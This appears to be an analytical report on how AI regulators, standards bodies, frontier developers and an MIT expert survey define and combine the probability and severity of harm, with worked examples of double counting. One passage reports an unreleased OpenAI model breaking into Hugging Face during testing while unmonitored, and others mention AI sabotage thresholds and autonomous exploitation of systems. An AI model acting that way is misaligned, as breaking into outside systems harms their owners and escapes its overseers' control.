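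The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May, classify systems under Annex III without estimating probability or severity. The only test is whether the system's intended purpose includes a listed use. For example, software that rates individuals' creditworthiness is covered, while software that rates only companies from their accounts is not.

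Providers can claim an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk of harm. They have to show that the system meets one of four conditions, such as performing a narrow procedural task or preparing work for someone else, but they don't have to estimate the risk itself. Systems that profile people can't qualify. The conditions are a proxy for low risk, and may be a poor one when a narrow task has serious consequences.

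Adding a human reviewer doesn't remove a system from the high-risk category either. The Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so the Commission treats oversight as a duty that follows from classification. A company therefore can't use the same reviewer both to avoid the rules and to comply with them. It can still count the reviewer when it estimates the probability of harm, but only once.

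The May text was a draft, and the Commission planned to revise it after the consultation. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

### The draft standard prEN 18228

Providers of high-risk systems will still have to estimate risks, and a European standard is meant to help them do it. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (draft prEN 18228, 2026) names probability and severity as the "two key components" of risk. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but not risks to the provider's own business, so the estimate excludes any fine the company expects. Providers have to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but they choose the levels themselves.

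The definitions appear in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue entry with an extract from the draft. The draft uses the Guide 51 definition of risk. Its definition of severity, a "measure of the possible consequences of a hazard", comes from ISO/IEC Guide 63. This measure need not be a number.

Risk depends on the severity of a particular harm, but one hazard can lead to many harms. A provider makes a pairing error by combining the severity of a hazard's worst possible harm with the probability of any harm at all. The guidance for ISO 14971 makes this error less likely by giving each harm its own probability.

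A note in the draft creates another difficulty by placing the possibility to "avoid or limit the harm" under probability. Avoiding a harm does make it less probable, but limiting a harm usually makes it less severe. Suppose a system wrongly stops payments to 1% of claimants. Without help, each loses €900. A telephone service restores payments quickly in 80% of cases, which cuts the loss to €90:

| Severity | Probability | Expected loss per claimant |
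|---|---|---|
| Each loss separately | Each loss's own probability | 0.002 × €900 + 0.008 × €90 = €2.52 |
| Average loss with the service (€252) | Any wrongful stop (0.01) | €2.52 |
| Average loss with the service (€252) | A stop that the service doesn't fix quickly (0.002) | €0.50 |

The note is consistent with the first row, where the service makes the €900 loss less probable and the €90 loss more probable. In the last row, the provider counts the service twice, and the result is a fifth of the correct figure.

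For fundamental rights, the draft counts any interference as a harm, even if the person suffers no loss or never finds out. Reading someone's private data without consent is already a harm. This shortens the chain of events, because the provider doesn't need to estimate whether the intrusion leads to something worse. If it does, as when a stalker finds an address, the provider needs a separate entry for that further harm, with its own severity and probability.

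There is still little published criticism of the standard's approach to probability and severity. PulseAugur's *EU AI standard prEN 18228 fails to address decision-making*, an AI-generated summary of a social media post, objects that multiplying probability by severity can hide the difference between frequent small errors and rare severe failures. Kaplan and Garrick made the same point about expected loss in 1981. The objection applies to any provider who keeps only the multiplied score, but the draft's definition doesn't require multiplication, and providers can record both ratings. According to the summary, some AI failures also appear only after release. The draft has a section on collecting and reviewing information after a product reaches the market, but how well this works will depend on what providers do with the information.

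The drafting group finished its text in December 2025, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), and the formal enquiry began on 7 May 2026. The national comment period ended on 1 July in Sweden, according to SIS (2026), and on 11 November in Germany, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). iTeh Standards lists 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date, so the definition of severity and the note on limiting harm could still change. If the EU then cites the standard in its Official Journal, providers who follow it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

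## Risk thresholds and hazard scores at AI companies

The companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 of them promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable". Twelve companies have since published safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared these frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The leading companies' thresholds mostly describe what a model can do, not how likely it is to cause harm.

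### What the latest frameworks specify

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This severity level doesn't depend on how likely the harm is. But the framework's two thresholds, High and Critical, refer to capabilities. For example, a model reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI links this capability to a "significantly increased" likelihood of attacks but gives no number.

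OpenAI considers probability in the next step. Once a model reaches High, the company judges how likely severe harm is with safeguards in place, and it won't release the model until the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At Critical, this requirement also applies during development.

OpenAI's Astra model shows how the thresholds work. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, confirmed that Astra had reached that level. With the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This finding led to stronger safeguards, but it is not an estimate of how likely an attack is or how much damage one would do.

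Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence. Despite the word "risk", the definition covers only severity. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's point of comparison is consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Its thresholds depend on what AI systems can do or how much people rely on them. One applies when Anthropic's models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost.

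Another Anthropic threshold concerns sabotage by AI systems that leads to "substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". The direct result of the sabotage is a change in probability, which an assessor can easily leave out or count twice. In an invented example, sabotage has a 1% chance of occurring and would raise the chance of a catastrophe by two percentage points. It therefore adds 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000, to the chance of a catastrophe. Pairing the severity of the catastrophe with the 1% chance of sabotage would overstate the risk by a factor of 50. An assessor who rates sabotage as only 2% as bad as a catastrophe, and pairs that rating with the one-in-5,000 chance, counts the 2% twice.

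Google DeepMind (2025) uses "critical capability levels" and added "tracked capability levels" in April 2026. It aims to address risks "in proportion to their severity", a phrase that, read literally, leaves out probability. The chipmaker NVIDIA, whose framework applies from August 2025, rates each hazard with a formula discussed below.

| Framework | Severity | Probability | What determines the level of scrutiny |
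|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | In words, such as "significantly increased" | Capability |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | In words, with COVID-19 as a comparison for new weapons | In words, such as "significantly more likely" | Capability or extent of use |
| NVIDIA, August 2025 | Duration and speed of onset | Four levels, from very low to high | Use, capability and autonomy |

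The EU's AI Act requires measures for managing systemic risks to take account of "their severity and probability", but its wording doesn't set an amount of harm or a probability that would be unacceptable. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, and Touzet and colleagues note that the code also calls on them to model these risks.

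### Two meanings of "severe risk"

A "severe risk" can mean a risk of severe harm, however unlikely, or a high level of risk, which takes probability into account. The Seoul summit texts use both senses. The companies promised to set thresholds for "severe risks", while the governments' statement refers to thresholds at which "the level of risk" would be severe. OpenAI's framework usually avoids the ambiguity by writing "risk of severe harm", but it also mentions models that could "pose severe risks".

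Suppose a company has promised not to release any model that poses a severe risk, and two of its managers have to apply the promise to two models (the figures are invented):

| | Possible harm | Probability per year | Expected deaths per year | "Severe" describes the harm | "Severe" describes the level of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | An attack that kills 5,000 people | 1 in 1 million | 0.005 | Don't release | Release |
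| Model B | Wrong medical advice that kills 20 people | 0.9 | 18 | Release | Don't release |

The two managers agree on every number in the table but block different models. The first uses OpenAI's severity level of thousands of deaths and blocks only Model A, while the second compares expected deaths and blocks only Model B.

The ambiguity can also cause double counting. If the second manager calls Model B a "severe risk" because of its high probability, a colleague might enter "severe" in the severity column of a matrix and then enter the probability on the other axis, counting it twice. The wording may also matter legally, because a California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

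### The 2024 proposal for risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes limits that pair a likelihood with a severity. For example, a company might decide that its model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Other industries already have such limits. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between two such limits, operators typically have to reduce the risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

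A threshold can consist of one pair of severity and probability values or several. Koessler and colleagues reproduce a standard diagram that plots the number of deaths against the frequency of accidents that kill *at least* that many people. A line marks the limit, and it slopes downwards because people tolerate large accidents less often than small ones. The line limits the kind of risk curve that Kaplan and Garrick recommended.

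One possible line is F = 0.1 / N, where F is the highest tolerated probability per year of at least N deaths. A stricter line, F = 0.1 / N², falls faster. Both are illustrations, not limits that anyone has proposed for AI:

| Deaths (N) | Limit with 0.1 / N | Limit with 0.1 / N² |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| At least 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| At least 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
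| At least 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| At least 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

On the first line, the number of deaths multiplied by the limit is always 0.1. A system exactly on that line, up to a maximum of 10,000 deaths, would cause more deaths than that, about one a year on average, because each limit also covers all larger accidents. The second line gives extra weight to large accidents, which is legitimate because the weight is visible in the formula and assessors don't change their estimates.

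Suppose an AI system has a one in 2,000 chance per year of killing at least 100 people and a one in 5,000 chance of killing at least 1,000. Under the first line, the limits are one in 1,000 for 100 deaths and one in 10,000 for 1,000 deaths, so the system passes at 100 but fails at 1,000. If an assessor records the larger accident as "about 100 deaths" because it is so unlikely, the limit for that accident rises to one in 1,000 and the system passes. The low probability is then counted twice, first to reduce the recorded severity, which raises the limit, and again when it is compared with that limit.

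Koessler and colleagues allow severity scales to use events that can lead to harm, such as a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon. The probability of such an event is usually easier to estimate than the probability of the harm itself, but it is harder to decide what probability to tolerate. A limit set for deaths can't simply be reused for acquisition, because many of the weapons acquired might never kill anyone.

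### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, with a risk model that traces the path from a capability to a harm. They did not want companies to base release decisions on risk thresholds alone.

As an example, take the limit of one in 10,000 per year for at least 1,000 deaths. Suppose that two groups a year try to build a weapon with a model's help and couldn't build one without it, and that one finished weapon in 100 kills at least 1,000 people. If c is the chance that the model's help is good enough, the yearly probability is about

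2 × c × 0.01 = 0.02c

The probability stays within the limit as long as c is at most 0.5%. If safeguards stop 98% of attempts, the probability falls to 0.0004c and c can be as high as 25%. This gives the company a capability threshold it can test for, and outsiders can see which assumptions produced it.

The calculation must count the safeguards only once. Suppose a model's help would be good enough 80% of the time without safeguards. The probability with safeguards is 0.0004 × 0.8 = 0.00032, about three times the limit. But if testers measure the capability with the safeguards switched on, the success rate is only 0.8 × 0.02 = 1.6%. Putting that figure into the formula, which already accounts for the safeguards, gives 0.0004 × 0.016 = 0.0000064, far below the limit, so the company would release a model that it should have held back.

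### What companies have adopted since

Companies have adopted little of this proposal. xAI was a partial exception in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (July 2025). For stating tolerated risk as scenarios with probabilities, xAI scored 75%, OpenAI 10%, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta zero. For stating it fully as numerical severity multiplied by numerical probability, xAI scored 50% and the others zero. But xAI's framework was still a draft, and the company replaced it in August. In the December review by Stelling and colleagues, all twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, and none had published probability or severity scores for the risks in its framework.

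These scores measure what companies put in their frameworks, so a company may do more internally. They also predate the current version of Anthropic's policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version tied each capability level to safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Since February 2026, Anthropic has instead committed to publishing reports that "quantify risk" across its released models. For each threat, it has to assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic has therefore adopted the idea of estimating risk directly, but the policy's thresholds don't include a numerical limit on that risk.

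### Likelihood and severity in broad bands

Numerical limits are useful only if someone can estimate the risk. In the 2025 framework by Wisakanto and colleagues, assessors use only broad bands, each about a factor of ten wide, because AI has too little accident history for precise figures. They start with features of the system, such as its capabilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use. They break each path from these features to a harm into steps, then use reference examples to choose a likelihood band and a severity band for the whole path. A workbook combines the estimates for all paths into a report card.

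Evidence can come from both theory and tests. If the harm involves unauthorised access to sensitive data, for example, analysts can list the possible ways in while testers find out which ones work. The following path, with invented figures, ends with criminals using stolen hospital records to blackmail patients:

| Step | Probability, given the previous step | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent finds a way into the records in a given year | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.03 |
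| The hospital's security fails to stop it | 0.1 to 1 | 0.3 |
| Criminals obtain the records and blackmail patients | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Whole path | 0.00001 to 0.01 | 0.00027 |

The central estimate of the path's probability falls in the band from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. If blackmail would affect about 3,000 patients, the severity band might be 1,000 to 10,000 people. Criminals rarely use stolen records for blackmail, but the assessor shouldn't choose a lower severity band for that reason, since the third step already accounts for it.

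The example also shows a drawback of breaking a path into steps. The estimate for each step could be off by a factor of ten, so the estimate for the whole path could be off by a factor of 1,000 if all the errors go in the same direction. Assessors could instead estimate the whole path at once. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a researcher who helped develop a step-by-step model argues against this because experts asked for a single overall estimate may each have a different scenario in mind.

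The researcher acknowledges that the model also has the weakness of treating all its quantities as independent, although attacks may become more common once attackers see that they are profitable. Suppose that half of all years have one attack costing €1 million, and the other half have nine attacks costing €9 million each. Multiplying the average number of attacks (five) by the average of the two costs per attack (€5 million) gives €25 million a year. The correct average is (€1 million + €81 million) / 2 = €41 million. Even though probability and severity are rated honestly and separately here, the result is too low because they rise together.

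### NVIDIA's score from 1 to 64

NVIDIA is one of the twelve companies in the December 2025 review, where its framework scored 11% for risk analysis and evaluation. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe how the company scores hazards. The formula has the same three-part structure as the risk priority number in failure analysis:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

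| Factor | Part | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Frequency | Very low 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 |
| Severity | Duration | Transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 |
| Severity | Speed of onset | Gradual 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 |
| Observability | Detectability | Easy to detect 0.5, hard to detect 1, latent fault 2 |
| Observability | Predictability | Localised 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 |

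The lowest score is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 and the highest is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Nothing under severity records how many people a hazard harms or how badly. "Localised" might suggest that few people are affected, but it belongs to predictability. Three invented hazards, all with low frequency, hard to detect and uniform, show the result:

| Hazard | Duration + speed of onset | Score |
|---|---|---|
| An AI assistant deletes a user's only copy of a holiday photo | 2 + 2 = 4 | 16 |
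| Bad dosing advice slowly and permanently damages the kidneys of 10,000 patients | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 10 |
| An AI controller cuts a hospital's power for a few minutes and 20 patients die | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 | 10 |

The lost photo gets the highest score. The power cut scores low because Simkin and colleagues apply duration to the hazard, which is over in minutes, even though the deaths it causes are permanent. The severity factor therefore measures how a hazard develops over time, not how much harm it does. Duration can be relevant to severity, as it is in human rights assessments, but it can't replace a measure of the harm's size.

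Speed of onset also overlaps with detectability, since both affect whether anyone can step in. A permanent hazard with medium frequency that is gradual, easy to detect and uniform scores 3 × 2.5 × 1.5 = 11.25. If the hazard is instantaneous instead, the score rises to 18. If the team also rates it as hard to detect, only because nobody would have time to react, the score rises to 24 and the lack of time is counted twice.

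The document's worked example also has an error. It gives disinformation a score of 49, which no combination of the values can produce. The nearest possible scores are 48 and 64. The example then lowers the score to 5 by blocking harmful prompts, limiting usage rates and adding hidden watermarks. A drop from 48 to 5 is possible if frequency falls from high to very low, onset slows from instantaneous to rapid, and a latent fault becomes easy to detect. But a rate limit can also reduce how often disinformation appears, so a team could easily count it under both speed of onset and frequency. Neither score measures how many people the disinformation would reach or what it would lead them to do.

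Simkin and colleagues argue that exact quantities offer little insight because people perceive risks differently, and that comparing risks across models is more useful. This is a reasonable argument against false precision, but the lost photo ranks above the kidney damage in this kind of comparison.

The company considers the stakes indirectly, in an earlier screening that rates each product from 1 to 5. An intended use in retail rates 1, healthcare 3 and defence 4, and the highest rating among use, capabilities and autonomy determines who must approve the product. Ordinary safeguards don't lower this rating, so a vision system for self-driving vehicles stays at 3 even if it works perfectly. A team therefore can't use the same safeguard both to avoid scrutiny and to lower the hazard score. But two hazards in the same hospital product start with the same rating, even if one can kill patients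 and the other can only delay their bills. Adding a factor for the size of the harm would fix this.

### The case for capability thresholds

Companies have good reasons to prefer capability thresholds. They can test whether a model helps a novice make a weapon. The chance that someone uses the model to kill thousands is harder to estimate, because it depends on how many people want to, what else they need and how well society defends itself. OpenAI notes that safeguards may be necessary against harms that have never occurred, for which there are no accident records. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, adds that methods for assessing threats from autonomous AI are still developing. Koessler and colleagues largely agree, as they consider current risk estimates highly unreliable and warn that a numerical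 limit would give companies an incentive to produce low estimates.

Capability thresholds also avoid one kind of double counting, because they have no separate probability rating to mix with severity, but they still require someone to judge probability. When OpenAI decides that a capability "significantly" increases the likelihood of attacks, it is judging probability without recording a number. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly considered whether a capability *could* cause large-scale harm. This can make thresholds too strict if other obstacles make the harm unlikely. It can also make them inconsistent, since thresholds for biology and cyberattacks may allow very different levels of risk without anyone noticing.

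Touzet and colleagues add that capability tests miss how attackers behave and which targets they choose, and that one test often measures several capabilities at once. Capabilities can also be hard to judge. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. OpenAI is now rewriting its framework and requires monitoring for its most capable training runs.

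The breach weakens the argument that capabilities are a solid basis for decisions while probabilities are guesswork, though it doesn't show that OpenAI could have estimated the probability of harm any better. A company can keep using capability thresholds to trigger safeguards and still publish a broad probability band and a severity level for the harm each threshold is meant to guard against. Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit limit would also let people see when a company relaxes its standards, which is much harder when the limit is a word like "significant".

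## An expert survey that plots severity against likelihood

AI companies rarely publish probabilities for the harms they worry about, but the June 2026 survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports estimates from 272 experts for 24 risks. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland led the survey. Their method keeps probability and severity separate, but a chart on the project's website partly mixes them, because its severity axis includes the probability shown on the other axis.

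### How the experts rated each risk

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. They estimated harm only for risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

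For each risk, the experts estimated how likely five levels of harm were over the next five years by dividing 100 percentage points among them. MIT FutureTech, the research group that hosts the results, defines each level for ten kinds of harm. Three of them are:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | None, or under $10,000 | None, or minor violations |
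| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse |

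If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts had to use the highest level that any of those harms reached. A loss between $10 billion and $100 billion has no level, because the researchers raised the catastrophic threshold after a pilot test without closing the gap this left below it. They also acknowledge that harms at the same level may not be equally severe. Permanent authoritarian rule, for example, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

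This format makes it easy to avoid double counting. An expert who thinks a disaster is unlikely can put 2 points on "catastrophic" and 98 on "negligible", so they have no reason to call the disaster "moderate".

The experts answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments take no additional measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. These descriptions were short, so the experts may have imagined different policies.

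### The main results

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. These five had the highest mean severity, which is the average of the levels from 1 to 5, weighted by their probabilities:

| Risk | Mean severity | Probability of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
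| Competition between AI developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

With pragmatic mitigations, the mean severity of every risk fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points. All 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, and five had more than a 10% chance: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

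These are averages of opinions, and they may be too high. The researchers note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Forecasting tournaments have estimated the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%, but one tournament defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

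Reading 21.5% as the chance of a million deaths would also be a pairing error. An outcome is catastrophic if it meets the threshold for *any* of the ten kinds of harm, so a $100 billion loss with no deaths is enough. The researchers argue that many safety frameworks would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. Their claim is plausible, but limits such as those for British nuclear plants apply to deaths, and the survey has no separate probability for deaths.

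Readers also cannot add up the probabilities of different risks, because the risks can overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The chance of a catastrophe from at least one of these two risks could be anywhere from 21.5%, if they always occur together, to 42.5%, if they never do. The experts also handled overlaps differently. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to other harms, such as unsafe releases. Another gave lack of transparency a low chance of harm because other risks on the list already covered its consequences.

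### How the chart's axes overlap

The project's best-known format for comparing risks is a scatterplot with one point per risk. According to MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, the horizontal axis is expected severity, calculated the same way as mean severity, and the vertical axis is the probability of at least substantial harm.

An outcome's level is 1 plus the number of thresholds it passes. A severe outcome, for example, has level 4 because it passes the thresholds for minor, substantial and severe harm. Averaging over all outcomes gives:

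expected severity = 1 + P(at least minor) + P(at least substantial) + P(at least severe) + P(catastrophic)

The vertical axis is P(at least substantial), the probability of at least substantial harm, which is also one of the terms in the horizontal axis. The terms for severe and catastrophic harm overlap with it too, since those outcomes are also at least substantial.

The table compares MIT FutureTech's own example, here called risk A, with an invented risk B:

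| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 20% | 85% |
| Minor | 30% | 5% |
| Substantial | 30% | 0% |
| Severe | 15% | 0% |
| Catastrophic | 5% | 10% |
| Expected severity (horizontal axis) | 2.55 | 1.45 |
| At least substantial harm (vertical axis) | 50% | 10% |

The formula gives 1 + 0.80 + 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 2.55 for A and 1 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 1.45 for B. B is twice as likely as A to cause a catastrophe, and whenever it causes at least substantial harm, that harm is catastrophic. Yet B is far below A and to its left on the plot, which makes B look both less likely and less severe.

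Expected severity can also change when the harm itself doesn't. Suppose that a risk either causes severe harm or causes none:

| Probability of severe harm | Expected severity | At least substantial harm | Severity if the harm occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 10% | 4 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 50% | 4 |
| 90% | 3.7 | 90% | 4 |

The harm is equally bad in every row, but the point moves both up and to the right as the harm becomes more likely. MIT's *Delphi findings* describes points further up and to the right as "both more severe and more likely", but in this example they are only more likely.

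Anyone who multiplies the two axes, as people often do with a risk matrix, counts probability twice. If p is the probability of severe harm in this example, expected severity is 1 + 3p, and the product is

p × (1 + 3p) = p + 3p²

When p rises from 10% to 90%, the harm becomes nine times as likely, but the product rises about 26-fold, from 0.13 to 3.33.

The overlap also makes part of the chart unreachable. An ordinary risk matrix puts a rare disaster in the corner for high severity and low likelihood. On this chart, a risk with a 10% chance of at least substantial harm can't have an expected severity above 2.3, even if all of that harm is catastrophic and every other outcome is minor. A 1% chance of catastrophe with no other harm has an expected severity of 1.04, which puts it near the low-severity, low-likelihood corner, among risks that hardly matter.

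In an extreme example, one expert commenting on the welfare of AI systems was more than 99.999% sure that the risk was nothing, but saw a 0.0001% chance that AI systems might suffer far more than all the animals in the history of factory farming. If that case counted as catastrophic and the rest as negligible, the expected severity would be 1.000004. The researchers left AI welfare out of the paper's main figures because their definitions of harm covered people and institutions but not AI systems.

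### Five levels for very unequal harms

Even without the overlap, averaging scores from 1 to 5 would measure harm poorly. Each step adds one point, but the middle levels are a hundredfold apart in money, and the step to catastrophic is larger still. Similarly, 100 deaths and 900,000 deaths both count as severe. The top level has no upper limit, so the end of humanity scores the same as a $100 billion loss.

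Suppose a minor outcome costs $100,000, a substantial one $10 million, a severe one $1 billion and a catastrophic one $1 trillion, all within the survey's ranges. A's expected loss is then about $50 billion and B's is about $100 billion. If a catastrophe costs only $100 billion, the expected losses are about $5 billion and $10 billion. In either case, B is about twice as large a risk as A, although its expected severity is much lower.

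The compression also affects the survey's ranking. Dangerous capabilities and competition have the same mean severity, 3.49, although the probability of catastrophe is 4.9 percentage points higher for dangerous capabilities, so competition must have a higher chance of reaching one or more of the lower levels. Moving 4.9 percentage points of probability from "substantial" to "severe" raises the mean as much as moving them from "severe" to "catastrophic", but the first move adds at most $490 million to the expected loss, while the second adds at least $4.4 billion.

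The difference of 4.9 points may not be real, because the two confidence intervals overlap and partly different groups of experts rated the two risks. But the choice of measure can decide which risks rank highest. AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human goals had about a 17% chance of catastrophe, compared with 12.8% for false information. Of the two, only false information is among the five risks with the highest mean severity.

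### When almost everything is at least substantial

The vertical axis causes a different problem because a single casualty or a $1 million loss, anywhere in the world within five years, is enough to count as "substantial" harm. Experts who thought AI had already caused this much harm had little reason to assign probability to the lower levels. One gave only 0.1% each to negligible and minor harm from disinformation, arguing that AI-assisted operations in Russia and Ukraine had already cost lives.

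In the published averages, dangerous capabilities score 3.49, with a 21.5% chance of catastrophe. Subtracting 1 and 0.215 from 3.49 leaves 2.275 for the other three terms in the formula. P(at least minor) can be at most 1, so P(at least substantial) and P(at least severe) must add up to at least 1.275. Since P(at least severe) can't be larger than P(at least substantial), the chance of at least substantial harm must be about 64% or more. The same calculation gives at least 64% for each of the other four risks in the table. The vertical axis is therefore better at showing whether a risk will cause noticeable harm than whether it could cause a disaster.

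Another expert objected that the severity levels ignore benefits. If 200 graphic designers each lose a $50,000 job for a year because of AI, the loss is $10 million, which counts as substantial. If a million software engineers each lose $100,000, the loss is $100 billion, which counts as catastrophic even if society is better off overall. This is a fair objection to using the ratings to decide whether AI does more harm than good. It matters less for comparing harms, although the levels give more weight to risks whose losses are easy to add up.

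Several experts also wrote about a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, which adds up to $100 billion over five years. One said that AI financial scams had already passed it. On this reading, steady fraud losses can be as catastrophic as an attack that costs $100 billion in a day. An expert who considered only single events would rate fraud much lower, so some of the disagreement may come from reading the question differently.

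### How people use the results

The researchers correctly label the chart's horizontal axis as a weighted average, and they do not multiply the two axes. They also publish the full distributions, which give readers enough information to avoid the errors described above. By default, MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* ranks the risks by their probability of catastrophe, but users can choose another view, such as the weighted average or the whole distribution. The main danger is that someone will copy two numbers from the scatterplot into a matrix and treat them as independent ratings.

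The project's explanations make this mistake more likely. MIT FutureTech describes risks in the upper right as "high-severity, high-likelihood concerns requiring immediate attention", which is how an ordinary risk matrix would be read. The rankings page describes the catastrophic figure as "the percentage who chose Catastrophic", but it is the average of the points that experts gave to that outcome. A figure of 20% could mean that every expert saw a one-in-five chance of catastrophe, or that a fifth of them were certain of it and the rest ruled it out. This difference matters because the paper reports that experts disagreed sharply about catastrophic outcomes.

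Reports about the survey have also merged severity and likelihood. Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, an article for MIT's business school, correctly describes the top five as the risks with the highest expected severity, but later calls them "the most likely to produce the most severe harms". That isn't true of false information, which is less likely to cause a catastrophe than AI systems with conflicting goals. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) instead describes five risks that stood out for their probability of catastrophe, starting with dangerous capabilities and weapons, and gives the percentages. This is clearer because readers can see that the figures are probabilities.

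### Severity given at least substantial harm

The chart would keep its two quantities apart if the horizontal axis showed how bad the harm is on average *when it is at least substantial*:

conditional severity = [3 × P(substantial) + 4 × P(severe) + 5 × P(catastrophic)] / P(at least substantial)

For risk A, this is (0.90 + 0.60 + 0.25) / 0.50 = 3.5. For risk B, it is 0.50 / 0.10 = 5. The vertical axis stays the same, so B is still below A but is now to its right:

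| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected severity | 2.55 | 1.45 |
| Conditional severity | 3.5 | 5 |
| At least substantial harm | 50% | 10% |

This fits the usual definition of severity and puts rare disasters in the corner where people expect them. A 1% chance of catastrophe and a 99% chance of no harm would have a conditional severity of 5 instead of an expected severity of 1.04.

Conditional severity would also show more clearly what safety measures do. A line on the scatterplot connects each risk's position under business as usual to its position with mitigations. Suppose a measure halves the chance of every level of harm above negligible for risk A. Its expected severity falls from 2.55 to about 1.78, so the point moves left as well as down, as if the harm had become milder. If the plot used conditional severity, which stays at 3.5, the point would move straight down. The paper's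 statement that mitigations would reduce "the severity of AI harms" is ambiguous in the same way, because a lower mean severity can result from less likely harm, milder harm or both.

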